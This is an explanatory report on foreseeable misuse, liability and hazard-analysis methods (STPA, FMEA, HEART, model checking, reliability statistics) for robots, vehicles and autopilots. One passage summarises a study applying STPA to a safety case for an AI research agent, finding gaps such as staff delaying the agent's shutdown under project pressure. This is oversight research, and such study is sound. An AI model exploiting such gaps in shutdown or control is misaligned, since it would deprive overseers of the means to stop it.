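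The Machinery Regulation already requires manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse and to try to reduce risks through design before relying on warnings, according to the text Certifico reproduces. Machinery law also has a term for people like the cyclist, "exposed person", which the draft in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021) defined as anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, whether or not they are using the machine.

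### Who pays after an accident?

Under the European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), people injured by a defective product, including software, can claim compensation even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under rules from 1985, so two identical robots could come under different laws. Neither the directive's main text nor its introduction says which rules cover a product first sold on 9 December itself.

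Whether a product is defective still depends partly on what was foreseeable. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people have a right to expect. In deciding this, a court has to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. The maker of a smart oven, for example, should consider what happens if a voice assistant switches it on by mistake.

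Two companies' robots that meet at a crossing aren't being used together in this sense, so the AI Act's phrase "interaction with other systems" is broader. But the directive's list isn't exhaustive, so a court could still consider the encounter.

The original proposal, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), referred to foreseeable "use and misuse". The final article mentions only use, but the introduction explains that foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the behavior of children.

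The cyclist would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she was hurt and that the defect caused her injury. A court presumes a defect if a product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use, but that doesn't help in accidents like this one, where the robot didn't malfunction. She might benefit from another presumption, which applies when a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

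If the court found the robot defective, the teenager's part in the accident wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, though negligence by the cyclist could. The supermarket couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of spoiled groceries, because only individuals can claim and property used solely for business isn't covered.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect. The knowledge that counts includes what emerges while the product is under the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still update a robot's software keeps control of it. After fifty reports of people trapping robots in cycle lanes, the manufacturer would find it hard to defend itself by pointing to what was known at launch.

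### Two engineering standards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault, while malfunctions are covered by a companion standard, ISO 26262. Engineers applying ISO 21448 look for functional insufficiencies, a term NHTSA later used in its warning about emergency scenes. An insufficiency may be a gap in the specification or a performance limit, such as a camera that can't see well in low sun. It leads to a hazard when the vehicle encounters a triggering condition, such as driving west at dusk.

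Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle operates, and they search for unknown ones through analysis and testing. They stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the standard doesn't require them to find every hazard.

ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The standard is for road vehicles, but the manufacturer of a pavement robot could also use its method of identifying insufficiencies in a design and the conditions that trigger them. The insufficiency would be the rule that the robot waits wherever it happens to be, and the triggering condition would be a person who doesn't move. The manufacturer might exclude the teenager's prank as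 feature abuse. It would be harder to exclude an adult who stops in front of the robot to answer her phone, which leaves the robot waiting in the same place for the same reason. A design change that dealt with her would also deal with most of the teenager's pranks.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The standard has long lists of topics for the company to address, including how people outside the vehicle behave, but it doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a technology. An independent assessor checks the argument. The company must also choose measurements that will show whether its assumptions still hold once the product is in service.

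The company might claim in the robot's safety case that blocked robots seldom wait in dangerous places. It could then count the minutes that robots spend standing in cycle lanes. If the figure rose from 2 to 20 minutes per thousand deliveries because teenagers had made a game of blocking the robots, the company would have to fix the robots or withdraw the claim.

Work done under ISO 21448 can supply evidence for a UL 4600 safety case. The standards have different weaknesses. An engineer using ISO 21448 can define an awkward case as abuse, while a company using UL 4600 can write a long, persuasive argument that is wrong. Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires them.

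### Testing duties in the United States

The US military has stricter rules about people who adapt. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic tests showing that a weapon works as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. Developers must also make the weapon robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. They must test it again whenever its software changes or, if it uses machine learning, whenever what it has learned changes.

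The teenager adapts much as an enemy does, though he isn't one. Volunteers who met the robot only once in a manufacturer's test would probably step aside. They might start playing the game only if they met the robot every day for several weeks.

The United States has no national performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA has started to develop one, along with the first major update since 2017 to its safety guidance for developers. In July 2026 it said it was speeding up work on the standards, according to Streetsblog. Several of its current proposals are narrower and adapt existing rules to cars without manual controls. For example, *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) concerns gear selection. The agency has also asked for comments on a draft United Nations regulation for automated driving, which could influence later American rules.

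US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that different testers can apply the same test and get the same result. Such a test is fairly easy to write for braking distance and much harder for coping with a crowd. A standard made up of fixed scenarios would mostly test what its writers had already foreseen. The opinion article in Streetsblog suggests that manufacturers should have to identify difficult situations themselves and show what their vehicles do in them. Regulators would still have to judge whether a manufacturer had searched thoroughly enough. The article also calls for limits on which actions remote assistance staff can authorise.

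### How far should foreseeability reach?

White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) says that core terms in the Act, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse", are either undefined or raise as many questions as they answer. Recital 65 refers to "readily predictable human behaviour", but "predictable" means nearly the same as "foreseeable", so the phrase is little help to a company trying to decide whether a prank, for example, is foreseeable.

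There is a good argument that designers have a broad duty to foresee failures. A manufacturer receives reports from its whole fleet, so it can learn more about how its robots fail than a cyclist who may meet one a week. If designers were responsible only for what they had imagined, a company could reduce its responsibilities by not looking for possible failures. People had been jumping in front of driverless cars for years, so the teenager's game wasn't hard to predict.

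The argument for a narrower duty rests partly on hindsight bias, people's tendency to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave one group evidence about whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of the group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A second group read similar evidence as jurors after a flood, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precautions.

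Under a rule from a 1947 American case, someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose it costs €20,000 a year to stop robots waiting in cycle lanes, and a serious accident would cost €500,000. An engineer who puts the yearly probability at 1% expects a loss of €5,000 and leaves the design alone. After an accident, a judge who thinks the probability was 10% calculates €50,000 and finds the engineer negligent. They disagree only about the probability, which the judge estimated knowing that an accident had happened.

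Records written before the accident can show what the engineers knew, why they accepted a risk, and whether the company dismissed a warning it should have taken seriously. Hindsight bias is a reason to judge designers on the evidence they had or could easily have obtained, but it doesn't excuse them from gathering evidence. Teichmann similarly argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that precaution and proportionality both shape what the Act requires of providers.

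Another objection is that providers can use a misuse they foresaw to blame someone else for it. Under Recital 65, providers should describe foreseeable dangers in the instructions so that the organisation using the system can take them into account. If the robot's manual warns against operating near schools in the afternoon, the manufacturer can blame the supermarket after an accident. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

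Some warnings are useful, since the supermarket may know when the local school closes and the manufacturer may not, but the cyclist never sees the manual. EU law partly answers the objection by requiring manufacturers to take design measures before relying on information for users. The introduction to the liability directive also states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A sentence in the manual would be a poor defence if the robot could easily have rolled another metre and waited on the pavement.

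## How can engineers look for these failures during design?

The law may expect designers to foresee that someone will push a robot out of the way, but designers still need a method for identifying such actions. Traditional methods look for parts that could break, such as a valve that could corrode. They are less suited to accidents in which nothing breaks, so some newer methods start by examining commands, feedback and people's tasks.

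### What a list of broken parts leaves out

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer takes each part in turn and writes down how it could fail and what would happen next. For the hospital robot that a nurse pushed into an alcove, some of the rows might look like this:

| Part | How it could fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Push sensor | Doesn't register a push | The robot drives off while someone is holding it |
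| Scanner | Misses a person ahead | The robot hits someone |
| Drive motor | Stops working | The medicine arrives late |
| Pharmacy screen | Goes blank | The technician can't see where the robot is |

None of these rows describes what happened that evening. One includes late medicine, but only as the effect of a failed motor, so the engineer might fit a better motor and consider the problem solved.

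Working through a list of parts can mislead engineers even when a part does break. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz that has the same rudder pedals as the real aircraft. The pedals often broke in the simulator but not in the aircraft. Someone who studied only the pedals might have strengthened them, or blamed the pilots. The cause was in the simulator's software, which didn't show the slight nose-down movement that an aircraft makes as it comes to a stop. Without that cue, the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to.

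Engineers also use fault trees, which work back from an accident through the combinations of events that could cause it, and they often give each event a probability. Leveson and Thomas object that this treats failures as random, although software and people don't fail randomly. A valve may stick about once in 10,000 uses, but the robot's software keeps it stopped every time someone pushes it and doesn't press the resume button. How often people do this depends on how the ward works, and no test of the robot would reveal it.

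### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backwards from a harm to its causes. Leveson and Thomas's handbook divides it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe commands, and work out why each might occur.

Suppose the hospital does an STPA before it buys the robot. The robot will use a corridor where nurses move beds, and it will pass through an automatic fire door that stays open until the fire alarm sounds. The door then closes, but it stops if it touches something, so that it can't crush anyone. The robot stops when anything moves close in front of it and waits until the way is clear. If it is pushed, it waits until someone presses the resume button.

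The analyst begins with the losses that the hospital can't accept. Two are enough here:

- L-1: A patient gets worse because a medicine is late.
- L-2: A collision, fire or smoke injures someone.

Next come the hazards for the system as a whole:

- H-1: An urgent dose is overdue. [L-1]
- H-2: The fire door is open during a fire. [L-2]
- H-3: A machine is moving too close to a person. [L-2]

The handbook advises keeping this list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out causes. "The motor fails" would be a poor entry because it would distract from other reasons a dose might be late. The analyst then turns each hazard into a constraint, such as "the fire door must be closed during a fire". Further constraints cover what should happen if prevention fails. For example, if a dose is overdue, someone on the ward must find out in time to fetch another.

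The analyst also has to decide what to count as part of the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. The hospital can change the robot's settings, the door and the staff's training, so it can include all three. A robot manufacturer working alone would probably leave out the door, which it doesn't control.

For the control structure, the analyst draws a diagram of who can command what and which information comes back. The same information fits in a table:

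| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy technician | Send the robot out; send a porter to it | A status on the screen |
| Robot's software | Drive; stop | Push sensor, scanner, wheel movement |
| Nurse | Press the resume button | Sees the robot standing still |
| Door controller | Close the door | Fire alarm, contact sensor on the door's edge |

This step can expose a flaw immediately. The technician has to decide when to send a porter, but the screen shows "waiting" both when the robot needs a lift and when someone has pushed it. Leveson and Thomas suggest using each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. In their example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. By the same reasoning, a technician responsible for rescuing a stuck robot needs a separate status for "stuck".

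The diagram also usually leaves out physical proximity, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge, and this matters for machines that share a space. Because the diagram shows commands and information, no line connects the robot and the fire door, which use the same doorway but exchange no signals. The analyst has to consider the doorway separately.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a command can lead to a hazard. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give one that is unsafe, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or apply it for too long. The analyst checks every command for all four:

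| Command | Not given | Given | Too early or too late | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's software: stop | The robot keeps driving towards a person [H-3] | **The robot stops in the fire doorway during a fire [H-2]** | The robot stops too late to avoid a person [H-3] | The robot stays stopped after the bed has passed [H-1] |
| Door controller: close the door | The door stays open during a fire [H-2] | The door closes for a test when an urgent dose has to get through [H-1] | The door closes after smoke has spread [H-2] | The door stops moving before it has shut [H-2] |
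| Technician: send a porter | **Nobody goes to a stuck robot that holds an urgent dose [H-1]** | The porter leaves another urgent delivery to go [H-1] | The porter goes after the dose was due [H-1] | Not applicable |

A full entry names the controller, the type of problem, the command and the context. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) gives the example of a computer that shifts a moving vehicle into "park". The context matters most. Stopping is the robot's safest action almost everywhere, so an analyst who overlooked the doorway and the fire would probably mark the stop command as harmless.

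Listing every combination of conditions can help engineers avoid missing a context. If the robot can be in the corridor, the lift or the doorway, with the alarm on or off and with or without an urgent dose, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 contexts to check for each command. But the list only helps if the analyst has included the doorway among the places.

### One scenario from the nurse and one from the door

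In the last step, the analyst asks why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a safe command might have no effect. In a case like the Mars Polar Lander's, Thomas traces the unsafe command back to the controller's wrong process model, and then to the misleading feedback that produced that model.

The same questions lead from the technician's entry in the table, in which nobody goes to a stuck robot, back to the nurse:

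1. The technician sends nobody because the robot seems to be waiting for a lift.
2. It seems so because the screen says "waiting", which nearly always means a lift.
3. The robot is really waiting for someone to press its resume button, because a nurse pushed it aside to let a bed through.
4. The nurse hasn't pressed the button because nobody has told her about it.

Each step suggests a different remedy. The screen could show "pushed: needs restart", the robot could carry a label, or the software could alert the technician ten minutes before a dose is due. The analyst should also consider rescues that fail, since a porter might reach the robot and not know about the button either.

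The entry in which the robot stops in the doorway leads back to the door:

1. The robot stops because its software registers a person close in front of it.
2. The software registers a person because the scanner has detected something moving and can't distinguish a door from a person.
3. The moving object is the fire door, which has begun to close because the alarm has sounded.
4. The door touches the robot and stops, as its designers intended.

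In this feature interaction, the robot and the door each wait for the other to move while smoke comes through the gap.

The hospital could mark the doorway on the robot's map as a no-stopping zone and let the robot enter only when there is room on the far side. But a robot that has to leave the doorway might push against a real person, so the analyst must add the new command to the table and check it in the same four ways.

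Both scenarios are easy to derive for someone who already knows what went wrong. During design, an analyst might have a hundred scenarios like these and no indication of which ones matter.

### How likely is someone to make a mistake?

STPA doesn't estimate how often a nurse will forget the button. Human reliability analysis tries to. One widely used method is HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which the engineer J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s. The analyst chooses a base error rate for the type of task and adjusts it for conditions that make mistakes more likely:

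P = P₀ × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

P₀ is the base error rate. Each M is the largest factor by which a condition could multiply that rate, and each A is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies.

Suppose the error is that a nurse who knows the procedure forgets to press the button. HEART's base rate for returning a system to its earlier state by following a procedure is 0.003. A shortage of time can multiply that by up to 11. If the analyst judges that it applies at 40% of its full strength, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error rate is

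0.003 × 5 = 0.015.

If staff move the robot 1,000 times a year, they will forget the button about 15 times instead of 3. This estimate can help a hospital decide whether a remedy is worth its cost, but it depends heavily on judgement. If the condition were judged to be at 80% strength, the multiplier would be 9 and the error rate 0.027. The formula can also produce impossible results, such as a probability of about 1.5 if three conditions each multiplied the rate by 8.

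HEART has a more basic limit when people do something unexpected, because an analyst can score only the errors on the list. The nurse in the alcove case didn't forget the button. She had never heard of it, so the probability that she would leave the robot stopped was close to 1. If one nurse in ten hasn't been told, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1135,

or about 114 stopped robots a year instead of 15. The arithmetic for the listed error was right, but most of the risk came from an error that wasn't on the list. The fire door scenario wouldn't appear in the calculation at all, because nobody in it makes a mistake.

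### Following an overtake from every side

Some analysts map a whole encounter between people and machines to see where one could catch another's mistake. Parnell, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Resilience engineering on the road*, did this for a car overtaking a cyclist. They started with 66 tasks drawn from road safety professionals who described their thoughts aloud as they overtook cyclists on real roads. They then drew an operator event sequence diagram, with a column each for the driver, the car, the cyclist and the road, and arrows showing how one event leads to another.

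The researchers used SHERPA, a standard list of error types, to identify possible errors at each event, such as omitting a check or steering too much or too little. They also looked for a later event that could prevent harm from the error. If the cycle lane is badly marked, the driver may still see the cyclist. If the driver doesn't, the cyclist may hear the car, and even a cyclist who doesn't hear it is probably safe while keeping to the lane. If the cyclist also strays from the lane, nothing later in the diagram prevents a collision.

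Parnell and colleagues drew a second diagram for a partly automated car. The car would detect the cyclist and decide when to overtake, while the driver could watch or do something else.

| | Driver in control | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 52 | 65 |
| Possible failures | 44 | 58 |
| Failures that could cause a serious collision | 25 | 27 |
| Failures with no later chance of recovery | 12 | 7 |

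The automated car has more ways to fail but fewer unrecoverable failures, meaning ones that nobody can correct. The driver's unrecoverable failures fall from nine to none, while the car's rise from none to seven, so much of the danger has moved from the driver to the car. The paper's total of seven unrecoverable failures with the automated car may be a mistake, since its figures for the car and the cyclist add up to eight.

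The comparison also favors automation in two ways. The second diagram has better-separated cycle lanes and cars that exchange data, so automation isn't the only improvement. And when the researchers rated how likely each failure was, they assumed the automation worked, which made its failures unlikely by definition. In the Tempe crash, the car's software failed at this kind of task.

The diagram is still useful for finding places where the cyclist is the last safeguard. But it begins with a list of the tasks in a normal overtake, so it won't include a cyclist turning back to pick up a dropped glove unless an analyst thinks to add that.

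### When advice comes too fast or too late

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) focuses on the moments when a person and a machine exchange information. It treats the person and the machine as each running a cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. The analyst draws the two cycles side by side, marks every point where they exchange information, and asks how each exchange could go wrong. The analyst then traces each problem back to its causes and forward to its effects.

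Engineers can look for these failures by asking two sets of questions. The first is about whether people will use the machine's output as its designer intended, and it uses Parasuraman and Riley's categories of misuse, disuse and abuse. The second is about the output itself, including how accurate it is, whether its errors follow a pattern and whether a small change in the input can change it completely. For example, a light that turns green above 50% and red below it will flicker if the reading hovers around 50%. A designer can prevent this by making the light turn green only above 55% and red only below 45%.

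Larwood and colleagues' main example is an imaginary AI program that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. In the real incident that inspired it, in December 2023, a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The program might change its recommendation every few seconds, or give one that takes too long to understand. A controller who finds this unhelpful may start to ignore the program, including when it is right. Faced with the same fault, another controller may follow the program's advice without understanding it.

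This method would probably lead an analyst to the hospital's "waiting" status, because a machine uses it to inform a person. It is less likely to lead to the robot and the fire door, since neither is a person. Larwood and colleagues intend the method to supplement established ones. Their example shows how the method works but does not test whether it finds more problems than others would.

### Hazard analysis of AI, and by AI

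STPA came from aerospace and similar industries, but the controllers it analyses can also be AI agents, the staff who supervise them and the managers above those staff. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Mylius found possible causes of harm that the sketch hadn't dealt with. Some were organisational, such as staff delaying the agent's shutdown because they are under pressure to finish a project.

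Mylius's STPA analysis was a paper exercise that listed 18 hazards but traced only one to its causes. The safety case was never meant to be exhaustive, so it isn't surprising that the analysis found gaps in it, and Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. Mylius recommends that AI companies try the method on a small scale and compare the results with those from their current workshops and expert discussions.

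Filling in hundreds of table entries is tedious, so engineers have started using language models to do it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) presents a program that makes it harder for a model to skip steps. The model proposes the hazards, controllers and commands. Ordinary code then creates four blank entries for each command, one for each way the command could be unsafe, and the model must either fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply.

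The researchers had five models analyze an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Both are older models, and a longer list isn't necessarily better. But the models followed the same procedure, so the fourfold difference suggests that the results still depend on the analyst even when the procedure is fixed.

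The blank entries also cover only the commands the model has listed. The hospital table above has 12 cells, but if a model left out the fire door, the code would create only eight. The model would fill them all, and the table would look complete.

Language models can make other mistakes in this work, such as citing safety standards that don't exist or writing requirements too vague to test. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 principles to prevent these mistakes and tried them on 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers. With the principles, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The researchers didn't use the requests when writing the principles, but they wrote both sets themselves, so a test written by others would be more convincing.

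In an early trial, the program also seemed to find many more of the hazards in its own design when it had the full set of rules. The improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under controlled settings, and the version with no rules found the most hazards. They had measured this by searching the text for keywords, which shows whether an analysis mentions a topic but not whether the analysis is correct.

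### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that FMEA, fault trees and similar methods found, as well as many others, often involving software. They also say that it took much less time. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts hadn't been told about, and only STPA found the cause. In one comparison, MIT researchers applied STPA to TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, and checked the result against an existing fault tree.

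The most persuasive tests are those in which the analysts weren't told about the accident, because they couldn't work backwards from it. But Leveson developed STPA, many of the comparisons come from workshops at her university, and the handbook doesn't give the numbers behind these claims. Sulaman and colleagues (2019), however, applied STPA and FMEA to the same forward collision avoidance system and concluded that the two methods delivered similar results.

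These findings may be compatible, because how much STPA adds may depend on who does the FMEA. An experienced engineer can add a row to the FMEA for "status is misleading" under the pharmacy screen. A less experienced engineer is more likely to think of this failure when using STPA, which requires the analyst to ask what the technician knows.

### Is STPA rigorous enough to rely on?

Critics say that STPA depends too much on the analyst. Thomas has been trying to reduce this dependence, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, starting with a few broad ones and gradually adding detail. This should help beginners who get stuck, let reviewers look for gaps, and make the last step more consistent. But the analyst still has to decide at the start which people and machines to include. In the hospital, a fire safety officer would be more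 likely than a robotics engineer to mention the door, so inviting the right people may help as much as a more formal method.

Another objection is that STPA produces no probabilities, which makes it hard to decide what to fix first. Mylius replies that there is often too little data on rare, severe events to estimate a meaningful probability, and that expert judgement may be the best option available. Analysts can also rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, and a guide from VTT, Finland's technical research centre, includes an extension for prioritising the results.

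That reply is reasonable for an accident with no precedent, but less so for a nurse pushing a robot, because the hospital could run a month-long trial and count how often staff push the robot and how often they press the button afterwards. Engineers could avoid the main weakness of each method by using STPA to find the scenario and a count or HEART to estimate its frequency.

STPA also has a reputation for being slow. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in the company's systems. According to the report on the trial, doing the analysis earlier would "likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If so, the time was well spent, but that judgement was made in hindsight, and Thomas co-wrote the report.

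There is little proof that STPA reduces accidents, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Finding more scenarios makes people safer only if the extra ones are real and someone acts on them. A direct test would need to be very large. Suppose a delivery robot causes one serious accident for every 50 years that a hospital uses it, and STPA halves that rate. Researchers would need to follow 200 hospitals for ten years, half of them using STPA, to see about 20 accidents without it and 10 with it. FMEA would be just as hard to test this way, so the lack of proof is not a reason to prefer FMEA.

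A hospital can check its own analysis without waiting for such a trial. Leveson and Thomas suggest turning scenarios into test cases. Before the first delivery, staff could send the robot through the fire doorway, sound the alarm and see whether the door shuts.

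## Can these failures be found before deployment, or are some inevitable?

A hospital that tests its robot in the fire doorway is checking for a conflict somebody has already thought of. To find the others, engineers could run a system's functions in every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly as functions are added. A system with 30 functions has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs and 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 sets of three. The functions in each set of three can start in six orders, which makes 24,360 tests, and repeating each test in ten kinds of weather makes 243,600. At a minute each, these tests would take about 169 days.

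Sets of three matter because some failures happen only when all three parts are present. The race condition that started the AWS outage, for example, required a slow update, a fast update and a clean-up.

Engineers can test every on/off combination of all 435 pairs of 30 functions in just eight runs. They switch each function on in four of the first seven runs, using a different set of four for each function. There are 35 ways to choose four runs out of seven, which is enough for 30 functions. Any two of these sets share at least one run, and each includes a run that the other lacks. So for every pair, there is a run with both functions on and, for each function, a run with it on and the other off. In the eighth run, all the functions are off.

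Two functions can both be on without conflicting. Call waiting and call forwarding can be active on the same phone line for weeks and conflict only when a second call arrives. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) attributes software failures to "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than excessive load. An engineer can put twice the expected load on a bridge to learn how safe it will be on an ordinary day, but software seldom has an equivalent test.

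### How many hours without a failure are enough?

A company can also run the whole system for a long time and count the failures. If they occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% when λ*t* is about 3. A company that has seen no failures in *t* hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*t*, a result known as the rule of three.

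To show that failures occur less than once in a million hours, a company needs three million hours of testing without one. Running day and night, one machine would take 342 years to reach that total, and a thousand machines would take about four months. If one failure occurs during the test, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Some requirements are much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, though it excluded software faults. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the limit isn't excessive. But showing that an aircraft meets it would take three billion hours of testing under the rule of three.

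Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. She would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before giving even odds on another billion.

A good track record provides only limited assurance. If a company has used the same method for *n* systems and all of them met their target, Littlewood and Strigini calculate a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too, again assuming no earlier opinion. After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that very high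 reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. RAND, an American research organisation, puts the 2013 US road death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. A robotaxi company would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse. The 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues covered about 50 million Waymo miles without a death. By the rule of three, the death rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human figure.

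These calculations assume that test conditions resemble those in service and don't change. Strigini made this point about mileage tests in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). The assumption is weakest for failures that people cause. Pedestrians who learn that a car always stops will change the conditions while the company is still counting miles. A software update changes the car itself, so the earlier miles are no longer direct evidence about the version on the road.

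### Comparing the machine with the pilot's beliefs

Model checking looks for problems before they occur. To check for mode confusion, an engineer writes down the states a machine can be in and the events that move it between them, then writes a simpler description of what the operator believes about the machine. A program tries the possible sequences of events and reports any that make the two descriptions conflict.

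Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, demonstrated this on an autopilot like the one in the MD-88 airliner. His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic simulator flights. One captain was climbing to 5,000 feet with "altitude capture" on, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at the selected altitude. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode and turned altitude capture off. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. At 5,000 feet the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500.

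Rushby described the machine with two facts: which of four modes was controlling the climb, and whether altitude capture was on. He described the pilot with one, whether she thought altitude capture was on. He assumed she would expect it to stay on until the aircraft reached the selected altitude, unless she turned it off herself. The aircraft would really stop there if altitude capture was on or the autopilot was already levelling off. The program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds:

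| Event | Autopilot's mode | Altitude capture | Will the aircraft stop? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No | No |
| Pilot turns on altitude capture | Vertical speed | On | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | **No** | **Yes** |

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a specification by hand, and they suggested keeping altitude capture on until the aircraft reached the selected altitude. When Rushby added their repair to his model, the program found a new mismatch. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold its current altitude during the climb, the autopilot would turn altitude capture off while she thought it was still on. Rushby corrected that, and the program found another mismatch. A pilot who changed her mind close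 to the selected altitude could turn altitude capture off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more correction, the program searched all seven states the model could reach and found no mismatch.

Rushby also modeled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether altitude capture is on, which produced many mismatches. He then added a light that showed the setting and had the pilot check it before every action, and none of her actions led to a surprise.

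Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied the method to cars in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*. They found 23 state changes that a specification left ambiguous, so two cars built from it could behave differently. In another check, they found 52 state changes that broke at least one rule about keeping the driver informed.

The program searches everything in the model but nothing outside it. Rushby said he had no idea whether his model matched the real autopilot, and the pilot in it never gets distracted or has to deal with several alarms at once. Model checking could have revealed the trap in the Air Inter cockpit, but only if an engineer had included a pilot who misreads "-33" on the display.

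### Simulated people and staged encounters

The NASA crews exposed the altitude problem because real pilots could do things the researchers hadn't planned. But a study with real crews can cover only a small fraction of the situations pilots might meet. Simulated pilots and pedestrians can go through millions of situations, though they do only what their programmers have made possible. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined simulated pilots with model checking to get some of the advantages of each.

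A simulator is particularly useful for encounters that are rare on the road. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once every 100,000 miles. A robotaxi would have to drive about 300 million miles to encounter this 3,000 times, while a simulator could produce that many encounters in an afternoon. If the car avoids the child every time, then by the rule of three its chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000 per encounter, or less than one failure in 100 million miles.

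That last figure is accurate only if the estimate of how often children run out is accurate and the simulated children move like real ones. A simulated pedestrian whose goal is always to reach the other side will never jump in front of a car for fun, as the man in the Cybercab video did. Similarly, a developer who tests an AI agent only against copies of itself won't see how it reacts to another company's agent.

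*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared tests built around risky scenarios with tests that accumulate miles, and found that neither was always better. Scenario tests are a more efficient way to check for known dangers. Accumulating miles can also reveal unknown dangers, but it may take a very long time.

### Causing faults on purpose

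Engineers who run online services sometimes cause faults in the live system to see whether it keeps working. Netflix popularized this practice, called fault injection, with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random. Fault injection can reveal that a backup doesn't start or that two supposedly independent services rely on the same database. Because the test involves the real system and real customers, engineers can observe how they behave instead of guessing.

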